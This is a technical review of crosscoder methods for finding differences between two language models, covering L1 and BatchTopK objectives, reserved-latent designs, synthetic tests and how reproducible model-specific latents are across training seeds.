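
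BatchTopK has no penalty on decoder length, so it doesn't shorten the vectors in this way. On Gemma, Minder and colleagues found both errors much more often with L1 than with BatchTopK.

### Does the seed decide?

Equal losses mean that the objective does not favor either solution. It is an inference that results would therefore differ across seeds, because training could still reach the same solution every time, for example if shared latents always form first. Minder and colleagues started training with the same vectors for both models, which might make that more likely.

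Even so, their L1 crosscoder contains pairs that look like mirror latents. They compared the chat vectors of its chat-only latents with the base vectors of its 1,437 base-only latents and found 109 pairs with a cosine above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents are active mainly in different contexts, in some cases almost exclusively. If the two are never active on the same text, separate latents fairly describe how the models differ. Pairs whose latents are often active together are closer to the tie. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a cosine above 0.9 with any latent whose Δnorm was below 0.6.

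This fits the arithmetic, but it comes from one run of each design. Minder and colleagues also examined the L1 crosscoder of Kissane and colleagues and found signs of the same two errors. That is evidence that the errors are not peculiar to one run, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because the two crosscoders differed in much more than the seed and the comparison covered kinds of error rather than individual latents.

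In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained L1 crosscoders with three seeds. They compared checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in training, for three models with about a billion parameters each. The crosscoders reconstructed the activations well across seeds, and using the reconstructions in place of the activations raised the language model's prediction loss by less than 0.2 in most cases. These figures can't distinguish a shared latent from a pair of mirror latents, because both give the same reconstruction. Crosscoders trained with different seeds could therefore reconstruct equally well and still differ in which latents belong to a single checkpoint.

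No published work seems to have tested this inference. One test would be to train two L1 crosscoders from different initial weights and look for concepts that are mirror latents in one run and a single shared latent in the other. If the tie matters, these cases should be more common between two L1 runs than between two BatchTopK runs. They should be more common still if each latent starts with unrelated vectors for the two models.

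The tie cannot be the only source of instability, though. The TopK autoencoders of Lim and colleagues are trained on one model with no L1 penalty, and many of their latents still depend on the initial weights. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also compares single-model autoencoders across seeds, and reports that 91.8% of latents had a match with a dictionary of 512 latents but only 54.5% with 32,768, although the larger dictionary also had twice as many active latents. BatchTopK crosscoders may well vary between seeds for the same reasons, even without the tie.

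### The pull towards shared latents

The objective can also hide real differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that the L1 penalty is twice as large for a shared latent as for a model-specific one, but a shared latent also reduces the error in two models. Suppose a latent lowers the error by 3 in each model that has the concept, at a penalty of 1 per model. The net gain is 4 for a shared concept and 2 for a model-specific one. If the dictionary is too small for every concept, its latents will tend to represent the shared ones.

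A model-specific latent could make up for this by being active about twice as often, for example by combining several unrelated concepts. In the Claude models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared, model-specific latents were active roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. The factor of two does not fully explain a tenfold difference, so something else probably contributes. In Gemma, Minder and colleagues also found that model-specific latents tended to be active more often, with both BatchTopK and L1.

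BatchTopK has a similar bias. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over a chat-only latent that reduces the chat model's loss by 1.0, even though the chat-only latent would have helped the chat model more.

Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by ranking the latents separately for each model, using f |d_A| for one ranking and f |d_B| for the other. This produced more chat-only latents, but also more Latent Decoupling, and no more latents that passed their tests for being specific to the chat model. This may be because a shared latent takes one slot in each ranking, and a pair of mirror latents together also takes one slot in each, which brings back the tie. The result is some of the better evidence that the tie affects training on real models, though they changed the objective and not the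 seed.

Crowding could make model-specific latents harder to find again. When several differences are about equally useful and there is room for only some of them, small variations in training may determine which ones get a latent. Latents that combine unrelated concepts could also combine them differently in each run. For example, a latent's vector might be the sum of three equally long vectors at right angles, one for each concept. If its counterpart in another run has two of those concepts and a new third one, built in the same way, their cosine is 2/3, which is below the usual threshold of 0.7 even though most of the content is the same. However, more active latents were more stable in the GPT-2 autoencoders, so the high activity of model-specific latents might make them easier to find again. Both effects are inferences that still need to be measured on crosscoders.

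### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed to relieve the crowding by setting some latents aside for what the models have in common. In this Designated Shared Feature (DSF) crosscoder, each designated latent has a single decoder vector d that serves both models, and a lower penalty than the rest:

|a − â|² + |b − b̂|² + λ_S Σ f |d| + λ_F Σ f (|d_A| + |d_B|)

The first sum covers the designated latents and the second covers all others. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents and set λ_S to between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ_F. The low penalty lets the designated latents be active often and account for much of the activity the models share, which leaves less of it for the other latents to represent. With this change, the model-specific latents became less active and, in the researchers' judgment, easier to interpret.

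For some concepts this also removes the tie. With f = 2 and a vector of length 1, the penalty for a designated latent is between 0.2 and 0.4 in units of λ_F, while the penalty for ordinary latents is 4 whether they are shared or split. But only about 4% of the dictionary gets the lower penalty, and the remaining latents keep the original penalty and its tie. The single decoder vector also assumes that a concept has the same direction in both models, which is reasonable for a base model and its fine-tuned version but less so for models from different developers.

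Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted the design to BatchTopK, which has no penalty to reduce. Instead, they allowed proportionally more of the designated latents to be active, trying multipliers from 1.5 to 4 and settling on 2. They also designated 10% of the dictionary, a larger share than in the original experiment. In both versions, the designer decides only how many latents must be shared. Whether each remaining latent counts as model-specific still depends on its relative decoder norm after training.

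### Reserved latents

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced, goes further and fixes the labels before training. It divides the dictionary into a set I_A for model A, a set I_B for model B and a shared set I_S. Without the constant terms, its loss is

|a − Σ f d_A|² + |b − Σ f d_B|² + α L_aux

where the first sum covers only the latents in I_A and I_S, and the second only those in I_B and I_S. L_aux is the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents, and α is its weight. A latent reserved for model A receives input only from model A's activations, and its decoder vector for model B is exactly zero. Model B's reconstruction error has no influence on how training adjusts it, so there is no pressure on that latent to become shared.

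The number of reserved latents is a design choice. In their main experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of 131,072 latents for each model, or 6,554 per model, and left 117,964 shared. They also tried 1% and 3%. Raising the share from 1% to 5% gives five times as many model-specific latents without any change in the models. The relative decoder norm, R, is also uninformative here, because it is 1 for every latent reserved for model A and 0 for every latent reserved for model B.

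In an ordinary crosscoder, the count of model-specific latents can be wrong, but it can also be zero. With BatchTopK and a cut-off of 0.9, Minder and colleagues found no latents specific to the fine-tuned model in two of the five model pairs they studied. Kassem and colleagues ran a control for their Delta-Crosscoder with no underlying difference to find, and the relative decoder norms of all non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. The relative decoder norms of reserved latents cannot move towards 0.5 in this way, however similar the models are.

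Training can still use the reserved latents, because one reserved for model A reduces the loss if it represents anything in A's activations that the other latents have missed, including concepts that model B also has. The auxiliary loss adds to this effect by training latents that have been inactive for 10 million tokens to reconstruct what the active ones missed. If the models were two copies of the same network, the unreconstructed parts of their activations would be the same, and the two reserved sets could fill with matching pairs of latents. BatchTopK would discourage this because each pair needs two slots, but using two reserved latents may still be better than leaving the concept out.

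In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, about 6,550 of the DFC's latents (5.0%) were dead. Even if all of these were among the 13,108 reserved latents, about half of the reserved latents would still have been in use. Llama and Qwen do differ, so this does not show what would happen with nearly identical models. But Jiralerspong and Bricken also state that most of the latents they identified as model-specific did not capture meaningful differences in behavior, and they ran into mirror latents in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models. Training a DFC on two copies of one model would show how many reserved latents are used when the models do not differ, and repeating it with another seed would show whether the reserved latents represent the same concepts.

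## Tests on synthetic data with known differences

Nobody has a correct list of the differences between two real language models to check a crosscoder against. Researchers can instead choose the concepts for two simulated models, generate activations from those concepts, and train a crosscoder on them. They can then count how many of the known differences the crosscoder finds. How well the results apply to real language models depends on how closely the synthetic activations resemble real ones.

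### The planted concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken built a test of this kind to compare their DFC, which reserves latents for each model, with older designs. They represented 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Models A and B each have 51 concepts of their own (2.5%) and share the other 1,946. To produce a pair of activation vectors, a program switches on a few concepts, gives each a random strength between 0 and 1, and adds up their directions with a little noise. The paper's appendix gives both 5 and about 20 as the average number of concepts active at once. Some concepts are more common than others, and some tend to occur together. They trained each crosscoder on 800 million pairs.

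A shared concept is active at the same moments and with the same strength in both models, but a random transformation gives it a different direction in model B. This imitates a comparison between models from different developers. The setup also makes every concept either fully shared or fully exclusive to one model. Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling, the errors that Minder and colleagues describe, arise when concepts are partly shared, so this test can't show how often each crosscoder design makes them.

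A concept counts as recovered if some latent's decoder vector has a cosine above 0.8 with the concept's direction. A match this close would almost never happen by chance in 256 dimensions. The threshold also rules out a latent that equally mixes two concepts at right angles, since its cosine with each is 0.71. An exclusive concept counts as recovered even if its latent looks shared, because recovery doesn't depend on the label. Jiralerspong and Bricken label a latent exclusive when R is above 0.8 or below 0.2. Every reserved latent passes this test by construction.

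### What each design recovered

On average over five seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or a DSF crosscoder, in which some latents must be shared. The gap was widest when there were fewer dictionary latents than concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken plot these results as curves and state the ranking in the text, but not the size of the gap.

The DFC usually had more false positives too. Some were latents labelled exclusive that represented a shared concept, and others matched no concept.

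The data put the DSF crosscoder at a disadvantage because each of its designated latents has a single decoder vector for both models, while the random transformation gives a shared concept almost unrelated directions in A and B. The best single vector lies halfway between those directions and falls short of the 0.8 threshold for both. The DSF design might do considerably better on a base model and its fine-tuned version.

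Jiralerspong and Bricken also tracked when the concepts appeared during training, using dictionaries of 2,048 latents. In all three designs the exclusive concepts appeared later than the shared ones, and the delay was smaller in the DFC. The delay probably occurs because training favours shared latents, which learn from the errors of two models instead of one.

The delay could matter more in real comparisons. The same researchers' crosscoders for Llama and Qwen had 64 times as many latents as these toy dictionaries but were trained on only an eighth as many activation pairs. If training ends while exclusive concepts are still forming, the seed may influence which of them end up in the dictionary. This is an inference that curves averaged over seeds can't test.

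### Why reserved latents help most in small dictionaries

A rough calculation can explain the pattern. It assumes that a dictionary has 1,024 latents for the 2,048 concepts, that each latent represents one concept, and that training favors the concepts that reduce the total error most. Representing a shared concept reduces the error for both models, so an exclusive concept has to be twice as common to reduce the total error as much. In the toy data, the most common concept is nearly eight times as common as the rarest, ignoring random variation. On these assumptions, a standard crosscoder would represent about half of the shared concepts but only about 9 of model A's 51 exclusive ones.

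Suppose a DFC reserves 51 of the 1,024 latents for each model. A reserved latent can reduce the error in only one model, whatever it represents, so shared concepts lose their twofold advantage in competing for it. The most common shared concepts already have shared latents, so the ones left over are relatively rare. About 25 of model A's 51 exclusive concepts would get a reserved latent. The other 26 reserved latents would represent leftover shared concepts and would therefore be false positives. With 2,048 latents, both designs have room for nearly all the exclusive concepts, so the DFC's advantage disappears.

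The actual numbers could be quite different, but the calculation gives the same trade-off as the experiment, with more exclusive concepts recovered but also more false positives. It also suggests that the number of false positives depends heavily on how many latents the designer reserves. If a dictionary of 4,096 latents reserved 5% for each model, model A would have about 205 reserved latents for 51 exclusive concepts, so at least 154 of those latents would have to be dead, duplicates or false positives.

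Jiralerspong and Bricken consider small dictionaries the most realistic case because a language model presumably has far more concepts than a dictionary has latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues assume the same of Anthropic's models and studied the effects of limited dictionary size in their own toy model. They present the work as preliminary.

When the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, exclusive and shared latents showed no difference in how often they were active. When it had 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, of which 500 were shared and 100 were exclusive to each model, the exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones. This fits the explanation proposed for real models, that competition for capacity makes exclusive latents dense (often active) and polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated concepts).

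The toy results support the first half of this explanation better than the second, because the experiments measured how often latents were active, not how many concepts each one combined. It is also not obvious that concepts had to compete for latents, since 1,024 latents are enough to give each of 700 concepts its own. They could still compete if some latents were dead or several represented the same concept. Two settings are too few to show how many spare latents would prevent this.

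In the DFC experiment, a latent that combined concepts in this way could fail to meet the 0.8 threshold for any of them. It would then count as matching no concept, even though it contained real information about a difference.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also tried to reproduce the near-equal numbers of exclusive latents they had found when comparing real models. In their basic toy model, the numbers followed the true proportions instead. They then tried a version in which both models drew on the same pool of concepts, but each concept had its own probability of being active in both at once. Concepts with a low probability became exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model.

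In this version, a crosscoder can report latents exclusive to each model even though both models have the same concepts and differ only in when they use them. The DFC's toy data has no such cases, so it doesn't show how a DFC would handle them.

### Are extra false positives acceptable in an audit?

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that the trade-off suits a safety audit, because missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a spurious one. In their 2026 Anthropic post, *A “diff” tool for AI*, they present the DFC as a high-recall screening tool and warn that a comparison can produce thousands of candidates, of which only a small fraction may matter.

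This is reasonable as long as the later checks can distinguish real differences from spurious ones. Latents that match no concept should be fairly easy to remove, since people or language models will struggle to describe what they respond to. A shared concept in a reserved latent is harder to catch because it is a real concept, so it will have a sensible description, and steering the model with it may well change the model's behavior. An auditor has to test the other model as well to expose the error. The researchers do this with a separate score that compares the effects of steering in both models.

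In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, more than 9,000 reserved latents were active and interpretable, too many to examine by hand. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore had a language model flag those that seemed important, and it flagged 602. Most of these concerned general safety topics such as violence or hacking, and many had a close equivalent among the latents reserved for the other model.

Each filter can also discard real differences. For example, if a DFC found 90 of 100 differences and the filter kept two thirds of them, the auditor would see 60. The auditor would see more with a standard crosscoder that found 65 and produced a list short enough to read in full. The filter's criteria may matter most for unfamiliar risks. The flagging instructions listed known kinds of harm, such as deception and censorship, and a general category for anything else concerning, but the filter could still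 discard a difference whose description looked harmless.

So the argument holds for an auditor who has the resources to check each candidate against both models. It does not justify treating the reserved latents as a list of differences. Comparing recall and false positives before filtering is also not enough to choose between crosscoder designs, because the auditor works with the candidates that remain afterward.

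### The same average or the same concepts

A design can recover the same proportion of exclusive concepts in every run without recovering the same ones. Suppose each run recovers 70% of them. If two runs recover exactly the same concepts, they share 70% of the full set. If every concept has a 70% chance of being recovered in each run, independently of the others, the two runs share 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% on average. The overlap could be as low as 40% if the runs tended to miss different concepts.

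Chances probably differ between concepts, since a common concept should be easier to learn than a rare one. If a concept has probability p of turning up in any one run, the chance that it turns up in two independent runs is p². The expected overlap is the average of p² over all concepts, which is larger the more the probabilities vary. These three cases all have the same average recovery:

| Chance of recovery in each run | Average per run | In both of two runs | In all five runs | In at least one of five |
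|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of concepts always, the rest never | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Half of concepts always, half with a 40% chance | 70% | 58% | 51% | 96% |
| Every concept with a 70% chance | 70% | 49% | 17% | 99.8% |

If the same concepts are missing every time, repeating the run doesn't help, and the researcher needs another design or a larger dictionary. In the other two cases, combining the lists from five runs would find nearly all the planted differences, but it would also include the false positives from every run. Keeping only the latents that recur in every run could remove many false positives, but it could also remove up to four fifths of the planted differences.

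Neither toy study reports this overlap. Jiralerspong and Bricken give averages over five seeds with standard errors, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe no repeated runs. A small standard error doesn't show that the runs recovered the same concepts. If each of 102 exclusive concepts had an independent 70% chance of being recovered in each run, the standard error of the recovery rate over five runs would be only about 2 percentage points, but any two runs would share, on average, just 49% of the full set. The standard error could be even smaller if concepts compete for a fixed number of places. For example, a reserved set with room for 36 of 51 exclusive concepts might fill with a different 36 in each run, and the recovery rate would stay the same.

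Overlap between runs is easier to measure on synthetic data than on real models. Because the researcher knows every concept's true direction, they can count how many runs recovered each concept instead of matching latents between runs. This only works if all runs use the same planted concepts, and Jiralerspong and Bricken don't specify whether their seeds changed just the crosscoder's training or the artificial data as well.

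*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) gives a concept-by-concept count for a related method, a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which each unit is a small block of directions instead of a single one. Blocks suit concepts that vary along a curve or surface, such as the days of the week, which a model may arrange in a circle. Jerpelea and Ananthram planted 128 concepts, half straight lines and half curved shapes, and trained ten featurizers with 256 blocks on the same data, changing only the seed.

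Lines, spheres, helices and tori nearly always had a block that reconstructed them well. Other shapes were reconstructed well in some runs and poorly in others, often because two blocks split the shape. But every concept had a single block that reconstructed it well in at least one of the ten runs. This pattern is closest to the middle row of the table, which has one reliable group and one that depends on the seed. Dictionary size alone didn't explain the failures, because concepts still split when Jerpelea and Ananthram used half or twice as many blocks.

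Those ten runs used data from one model, so applying the pattern to crosscoders is an inference. The same researchers also built a crosscoder from blocks, with 64 shared concepts and 32 exclusive to each model. It often put a concept exclusive to model A and one exclusive to model B into the same block, using different dimensions for each. Reserving blocks for each model made these collisions much rarer, though the researchers give no figures and describe no repeats with other seeds. An ordinary crosscoder is less prone to this error because each latent has only one activation, so two unrelated concepts could share it only if they rose and fell together.

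## Retraining on real models with new seeds and reserved-set sizes

Real models have no planted concepts to count, so a seed test on them has to check whether the differences found in one run appear again in the next. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran such a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using their DFC, a crosscoder that reserves latents for each model. Theirs appears to be the only published test that tracks individual model-specific features across crosscoder runs, and it covers five runs and ten political topics.

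### The five runs

Every DFC had 131,072 latents, with an average of 200 active on each token. The training data were 100 million pairs of activation vectors from the middle layers of the two models, half from web text and half from chatbot conversations. To make training more stable, Jiralerspong and Bricken began with 1,000 active latents per token and lowered the number to 200 over the first 5,000 of 100,000 steps.

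Three runs reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and used different seeds. A fourth run reserved 3% (3,932 latents per model) and a fifth reserved 1% (1,310). The researchers attribute the variation between seeds to initialization and do not say whether the data order also changed.

Each training run took about 24 hours on a single GPU. Describing the latents took about 500,000 queries to Claude 4.1 Opus per experiment, which may be a bigger obstacle to running many seeds than training.

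The table shows which runs had a reserved latent on each topic, according to the paper's appendix. The first seven topics belong to Qwen and the last three to Llama.

| Topic | 1% | 3% | 5%, seed 1 | 5%, seed 2 | 5%, seed 3 | Seeds at 5% | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
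| Hong Kong's status | no | no | yes | no | yes | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | no | no | yes | yes | no | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Falun Gong | no | no | yes | no | no | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | no | no | yes | no | no | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| South China Sea | no | no | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Native American history | no | no | yes | no | no | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
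| Conservative attacks on opponents | no | no | yes | no | no | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

The paper gives two fractions for the same feature in different places, one for the 3 runs with a 5% share and one for all 5 runs. American exceptionalism appears in 2 of the 3 runs at 5% and in both runs with a smaller share, which makes 4 of 5 overall. The narrower pro-China topics (Taiwan, Hong Kong and the debt trap) each appear in 2 of the 3 runs at 5%. The debt trap also appears in one run with a smaller share, so it is in 3 of 5 overall, while Taiwan and Hong Kong are each in 2 of 5.

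The crosscoder trained with the second seed has no Llama topic. An auditor who had trained only that crosscoder and looked for these political differences would have reported several for Qwen and none for Llama.

### What counted as the same feature

Jiralerspong and Bricken give no rule for deciding when two runs have found the same feature. For each run, the appendix lists descriptions of latents, which a language model wrote from the passages where each latent was most active. The table groups these descriptions by topic. The appendix doesn't report cosine similarities between decoder vectors or correlations between activations. "Found" therefore means that a run had a reserved latent whose description fits the topic, which is a weaker claim than saying that the latents match.

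The descriptions under one heading can differ a lot. For CCP alignment, the latent from seed 1 responds to Chinese human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists and religious groups. The closest description from seed 2 is about authoritarian governments and censorship in general, with an emphasis on communist regimes. The closest from the 3% run is about the communist governments of China and North Korea. These could be versions of one latent, or latents for different concepts that overlap on text about China. Comparing their activations on the same text would help show which.

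Some entries could have been scored differently. The 3% run counts as having American exceptionalism, but its nearest description is of persuasive political rhetoric, particularly strong claims about American politics and achievements. A stricter reading would make the total 3 of 5. The third seed counts as lacking Taiwan, although its broad latent for politically sensitive Chinese topics explicitly covers Taiwan's status. This looks like feature splitting, and it counts as a failure to reappear only if the claim is about a separate Taiwan latent rather than the subject.

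A latent may exist even if the table has no entry for it. If the researchers used a language model to flag important descriptions in the later runs, as they did in the main one, the model could have missed a latent with a vague description. The table also covers only the reserved sets, so the seed 2 run might have learned a latent for American exceptionalism in its shared set.

### What three runs can establish

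Three runs leave a wide range of possible reappearance rates. For a feature found in 3 of 3 runs, the exact 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from 0.29 to 1. A feature that turns up in 29% of runs would still appear in all three about one time in 40. For a feature found in 2 of 3, the interval covers almost every possible rate, from 0.09 to 0.99.

There are also too few results to show that the CCP feature is more stable than the others. If every feature had the same 70% chance of turning up in each run, 34% would turn up in all three runs and 44% in exactly two. Even with no failures, it would take 17 runs to raise the lower end of the interval above 0.8.

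These intervals still somewhat overstate how consistently features reappear, because the features in the paper's main text come from seed 1. Those features were certain to be in that run, so only the two additional seeds test whether they reappear. The CCP feature reappeared in both additional seeds and the American exceptionalism feature in one. Seed 1 has nine of the ten topics, so there were 18 chances for a topic to reappear in the other two seeds, and topics reappeared in 6 of them. That rate of one third is well below what "2 of 3" suggests, but it is imprecise because the 18 cases are not independent; seed 2 alone accounts for seven of the twelve misses.

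Five of the nine latents had a clear effect on what the model wrote when Jiralerspong and Bricken steered with them: CCP alignment, Taiwan, Hong Kong, the debt trap and American exceptionalism. All five reappeared in at least one other seed. The other four had no clear effect, and none of them reappeared. If steering effect and reappearance were unrelated, the chance of a split this clean would be 1 in 126.

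This suggests that a steering test on one run could help predict which latents another run would contain. But the pattern was noticed only after the fact, in nine topics from a single model pair. The researchers may also have searched the later runs harder for the features they meant to present. A proper test would involve steering with a random set of reserved latents, then looking for their counterparts without knowing which ones had worked.

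### Seed and reserved share together

The size of the reserved set varied across the five runs, so they are not repeats of one procedure. The Anthropic post about the paper leaves this out. It calls the findings "reasonably consistent" because CCP alignment turned up in all five runs and American exceptionalism in four. Treating the runs as repeats would give an interval of 0.48 to 1 for how often a run finds CCP alignment, but that assumes the reserved share doesn't affect what a run finds. The paper concludes that it does, and describes the discovery process as probabilistic.

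A latent about CCP alignment appeared both with 1,310 reserved latents per model and with five times as many, so the result doesn't depend on one particular share of reserved latents. However, the five runs don't show how often such a latent reappears at any one setting.

These results also give little evidence on whether a larger reserved set helps. The 1% run has two of the topics and the 3% run has three, while the 5% runs have nine, three and four. One 5% run therefore did no better than the 3% run, and the counts vary more between seeds than between most of the settings. Hong Kong, for example, is missing from both the 1% and 3% runs, but if it had a two-thirds chance of appearing in each run regardless of the reserved share, it would be missing from both one time in nine.

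Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that larger reserved sets are better at capturing fine-grained differences. This is plausible because in a small set, one broad latent may have to cover what several narrow ones would cover in a larger set. The only Qwen latent listed for the run with a 1% reserved set covers the Communist Party, the Cultural Revolution, protests and state surveillance together. Training several seeds at each reserved-set size would show whether this breadth comes from the size or from the particular run.

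### Ten topics and thousands of latents

Each 5% run has about 13,100 reserved latents. In seed 1, 11,107 of them were active, 5,929 for Qwen and 5,178 for Llama. The nine topics from that run are less than 0.1% of the active latents. The researchers chose them from latents with clear descriptions and for their political interest, so they are not a random sample. The researchers had also expected ideological differences because of earlier research on censorship in a Chinese model.

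The typical reserved latent could be more stable or less stable than those in the table, because in the single-model results interpretable latents recurred more often, but rarely active ones, such as those for narrow political topics, recurred less often. A reserved latent for a common grammatical pattern might reappear far more reliably than any in the table and be of no interest to an auditor.

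An unexpected difference would be a harder test, because nobody would know to look for it in the second run. The paper has one such case, from a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A latent on the GPT-OSS side controls whether the model refuses requests on copyright grounds. The researchers report no results from other seeds for this pair. The same comparison produced a CCP alignment latent on the DeepSeek side. This supports the claim that the method can find this topic, but the evidence isn't fully independent because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B.

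If the three 5% dictionaries still exist, calculating a match rate for all the reserved latents would require no new training. One could take each active reserved latent from one seed and look for its closest counterpart in the other two, first in the set reserved for the same model and then in the shared set. The first search would give the rate at which both the concept and its label reappear. The second would show how many of the missing latents had moved to the shared set.

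### Other crosscoders with several seeds

No crosscoder study seems to report a match rate over all its model-specific latents, although released code or unpublished work may contain one. Delisle and Tan (2026) come closest in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which reports match rates for whole crosscoder dictionaries. They trained TopK crosscoders with 8,192 latents on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. They used three seeds, which changed the initial weights but not the data order. A latent counted as reappearing if its decoder vector, covering both activation sets, had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the decoder vector of any latent in the other run.

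| Activation sets | All active latents | 50 most important | 50 most important, dominant direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of layer 12 | 66.8% | 2.7% | 91.3% |
| Two copies, dominant direction doubled in one | 60.4% | 3.7% | 83.0% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 72.7% | 2.7% | 93.0% |
| Layer 12 during training and at the end | 69.7% | 2.7% | 93.0% |

Only the last row compares two models, and they are versions of the same one. Its rate of about 70% for all active latents is close to the rate for two identical copies, so comparing different versions didn't make the whole dictionary less reproducible. The figures are broadly in line with the 44% to 68% that Delisle and Tan found for single-model autoencoders. This is direct evidence that an entire crosscoder dictionary can be about as reproducible as an ordinary autoencoder's, at least for small dictionaries trained on about three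 million tokens.

The second column of figures needs more explanation. In many language models, a few tokens have enormous values in a few entries of the activation vector. Because of these "massive activations", a single direction accounts for most of the variance, about 96% in the middle of Pythia-1.4B. A crosscoder can rebuild this dominant direction, p, with one latent that points along it, or with two that point along p + q and p − q. The q parts cancel, so q can be any direction. TopK doesn't penalize the size of the activations, so training does not favor any of these solutions over the others, provided they stay within the limit on active latents.

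Each seed then produces a different set. If p and q have the same length and another run uses a direction r at right angles to q, the latents p + q and p + r have a cosine of only 0.5 and don't match. Removing any of these latents upsets the cancellation and badly damages the reconstruction, so they fill the top of a ranking by importance. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the inputs and handled it separately, nearly all of the top 50 reappeared. Removing a random direction instead did not have this effect.

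This case bears on the tie between shared latents and mirror latents in L1 crosscoders. For that tie, the claim that equally good solutions would lead different seeds to different results was only an inference. This case shows that it can happen in crosscoders, although the tie is different and the L1 penalty has the opposite role. In single-model autoencoders on GPT-2, adding a penalty on activation size raised the rate for the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, because the penalty favors the latent that points straight along p.

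The problem probably affects the DFC runs less. Some of Qwen's activation vectors were ten times as long as the median, and Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded from the loss any vector longer than twice the batch median. They also chose latents by description rather than by importance. Gemma 2 2B, the model in the main comparison of base and chat versions, has a weaker dominant direction. In single-model autoencoders trained on it, 87% of the top 50 latents reappeared.

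Delisle and Tan report no match rate for model-specific latents because their TopK crosscoders produced none. They counted a latent as model-specific if its relative decoder norm R was above 0.9 or below 0.1. They also trained crosscoders with two forms of L1 penalty. The form that adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors produced some model-specific latents, including on the two training checkpoints, while the form that uses the length of the joined vector produced none. This agrees with what the Anthropic group had said about the choice of penalty. But the counts come from one seed, so it is unknown whether those latents would reappear with another.

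Neither Minder and colleagues, with their two Gemma crosscoders, nor Bayazit and colleagues, with their three seeds, report matching individual latents between runs.

Bayazit and colleagues, however, have evidence that a broad conclusion can survive retraining. Their crosscoders on three Pythia checkpoints suggested that early latents respond to particular word fragments and later ones to grammatical classes, such as plural nouns for people. Separate crosscoders on pairs of checkpoints showed the same trend. This agreement doesn't require any single latent to appear in both sets of crosscoders, and it would hold even if each run divided the grammatical classes differently.

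## Comparing crosscoder variants on the same models

Crosscoders of different designs can give very different lists of differences for the same two models. Sometimes one design misses a concept that another finds, so its list is incomplete. In other cases both find the concept but only one labels it model-specific, which may only reflect the cut-off or how a design defines "model-specific". Counts of latents can't distinguish these cases, so a comparison also needs a test of what the latents represent.

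### L1 and BatchTopK on Gemma

The most thorough comparison is the one by Minder and colleagues, between their L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Sorted by Δnorm, the 73,728 latents of each divide as follows:

| Label | Δnorm | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1.0 | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
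| None of these | | 15,546 | 11,216 |

The L1 crosscoder labeled 24 times as many latents chat-only and nearly 300 times as many base-only. Some of this excess was to be expected, because the L1 objective can cause a shared concept to be labeled chat-only. Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling to measure how much of the excess was spurious.

### How Latent Scaling works

The test takes a latent's activation f and its chat decoder vector d, and asks how well the product f·d explains the activations h of each model. For each model, it finds the multiplier β that makes this sum over tokens as small as possible:

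Σ |β f d − h|²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

β = Σ f (h · d) / (|d|² Σ f²)

The ratio ν = β_base / β_chat is near 0 if the latent explains only the chat model's activations and near 1 if it explains both models' activations equally well.

Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 tokens, always with f = 1, and d has length 1. If the chat model's activations contain the concept at strength 2 on all 1,000 tokens, β_chat is 2. If the base model's activations contain it at the same strength on only 100 of them, β_base is 0.2 and ν is 0.1. If the base model's activations instead contained it at strength 1 on all 1,000 tokens, ν would be 0.5.

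Two further ratios show why a label is wrong. The error ratio replaces h with whatever the crosscoder's other latents leave unexplained. A high value indicates Complete Shrinkage, in which crosscoder training has shrunk the latent's base vector to zero even though the base model has the concept. The reconstruction ratio replaces h with the crosscoder's reconstruction. A high value indicates Latent Decoupling, in which other latents rebuild the concept for the base model. Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

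Passing the test does not prove that fine-tuning created the concept. The sums give weight only to tokens on which the latent is active, so β_base can be near zero even if the base model uses the same direction on entirely different text. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new places.

### How many latents pass

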